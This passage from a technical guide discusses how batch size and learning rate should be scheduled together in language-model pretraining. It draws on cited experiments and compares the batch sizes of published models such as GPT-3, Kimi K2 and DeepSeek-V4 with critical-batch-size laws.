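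If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, η_t and √R_t shrink together, and the best batch size is constant. If the rate stays constant for 90% of the steps and then falls linearly, the batch should start at 0.53 times its average size, grow to 2.3 times the average, and stay there during the decay.

In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the calculated schedule improved perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 0.8% with cosine decay, 2.5% with a late linear decay and 14.6% with no decay. This order makes sense because a run without decay has the most noise left for a larger batch to remove. The advantage disappeared with training entirely in 16-bit precision, so it also depends on numerical precision.

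The Qwen3 experiments by Zhou and colleagues fit this account. Over 500 billion tokens, their batch that grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than the fixed batch of 4 million but took more steps, about 140,000 against 125,000. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size did not improve benchmark scores over leaving it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues explain that a higher learning rate adds back the noise that the larger batch removes.

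This seems to contradict the experience of Tao and colleagues, who needed slightly more than the square-root increase, but the two teams used larger batches for different purposes. The learning rate has to rise if the larger batch is meant to save steps without changing the course of training, but raising it defeats the purpose if the aim is to reduce noise late in a run at a constant learning rate. The old rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ therefore belongs in the sweep if the move from 1 to 4 million tokens comes partway through a run. The benefit of the growing batch also depends on weight decay, and it nearly vanished when Zhou and colleagues cut the decay from 0.1 to 0.01.

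*Seesaw* (2025) schedules the learning rate and the batch size together. It enlarges the batch at specific points, which reduced the time spent on sequential steps by about 36%. At or below the critical batch size, it matched the loss of ordinary cosine decay.

### Batch sizes in published models

Developers of large models have increased the batch size during training, mostly in a few steps chosen by judgement. GPT-3's batch rose from 32,000 tokens to its final size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens of training. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, started with a batch of 4 million tokens, which rose to 8 million after 252 million tokens and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. Kimi K2 instead used a constant batch of 67 million tokens. Li and colleagues, who collected these schedules, found no published figures for Qwen3 or its successors.

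*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro, whose batches grew from a small size to 75.5 million tokens for Flash and 94.4 million for Pro. The table compares the largest batch of four models with the critical batch sizes that the two data-based laws predict from the number of training tokens. The 20% law is from Zhang and colleagues, and the law for the 2018 definition is from Bergsma and colleagues.

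| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch | 20% law | 2018-definition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 million | 5.7 million | 19 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 36 million | 120 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 75.5 million | 51 million | 167 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 94.4 million | 52 million | 170 million |

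The three recent models fall between the two predictions, so their developers may have accepted using moderately more data to save time. This is only a rough check, because the laws come from runs of at most about a hundred billion tokens, mostly with AdamW, whereas Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon alongside AdamW. The values in the last column are also somewhat too high, because that law uses the fewest tokens that could reach the same loss, not the number actually used.

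The scaling rules for learning rates apply between runs of the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a batch 25% larger than Flash's. The square-root rule alone would raise the peak learning rate from Flash's 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, but Pro, the larger model, used 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

### When to override a calculated value

A sweep justifies replacing a calculated learning rate with a better one if the rates tested above and below the better one perform worse, and if its advantage is larger than the difference between repeated runs. The advantage should also remain after the learning rate decays. In the five-run example, the best rate meets these conditions when compared with the linear rule's rate, but not when compared with the saturating rule's.

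If the best value in a sweep is at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow. For example, Li and colleagues compared lowering the learning rate with enlarging the batch at three peak learning rates. The largest gap in final loss, 0.743, came at the lowest peak rate. When each method uses its best of the three rates, the gap shrinks to between 0.024 and 0.040. The runs with a growing batch always did best at the highest rate tested, so a wider sweep might have narrowed the gap further.

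A brief jump in the loss just after the batch size increases is not a reason to change the learning rate, because the jump should pass once the optimizer adjusts. A lasting bend in the loss curve, like the one Tao and colleagues saw, is a better reason to test a correction, even if the curve bends downward.

Repeated loss spikes, or a spike from which the loss never fully recovers, are a reason to lower the learning rate even if the formula supports the higher one. Divergence is a stronger reason, and it also casts doubt on rates just below the one that failed. Aach and colleagues recorded failures late in training, so a short trial can't show that such a rate is safe. If two rates give nearly the same loss in the sweep, the lower one is usually safer for a long run.

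A direct comparison of batch sizes should override an estimate calculated from gradient noise. The noise scale of OLMo 1B was orders of magnitude below its measured critical batch size, yet the run with a fixed batch of 4,096 documents finished within 0.01 of the best loss. Limiting the batch to the noise scale would have required many more steps for little or no benefit.
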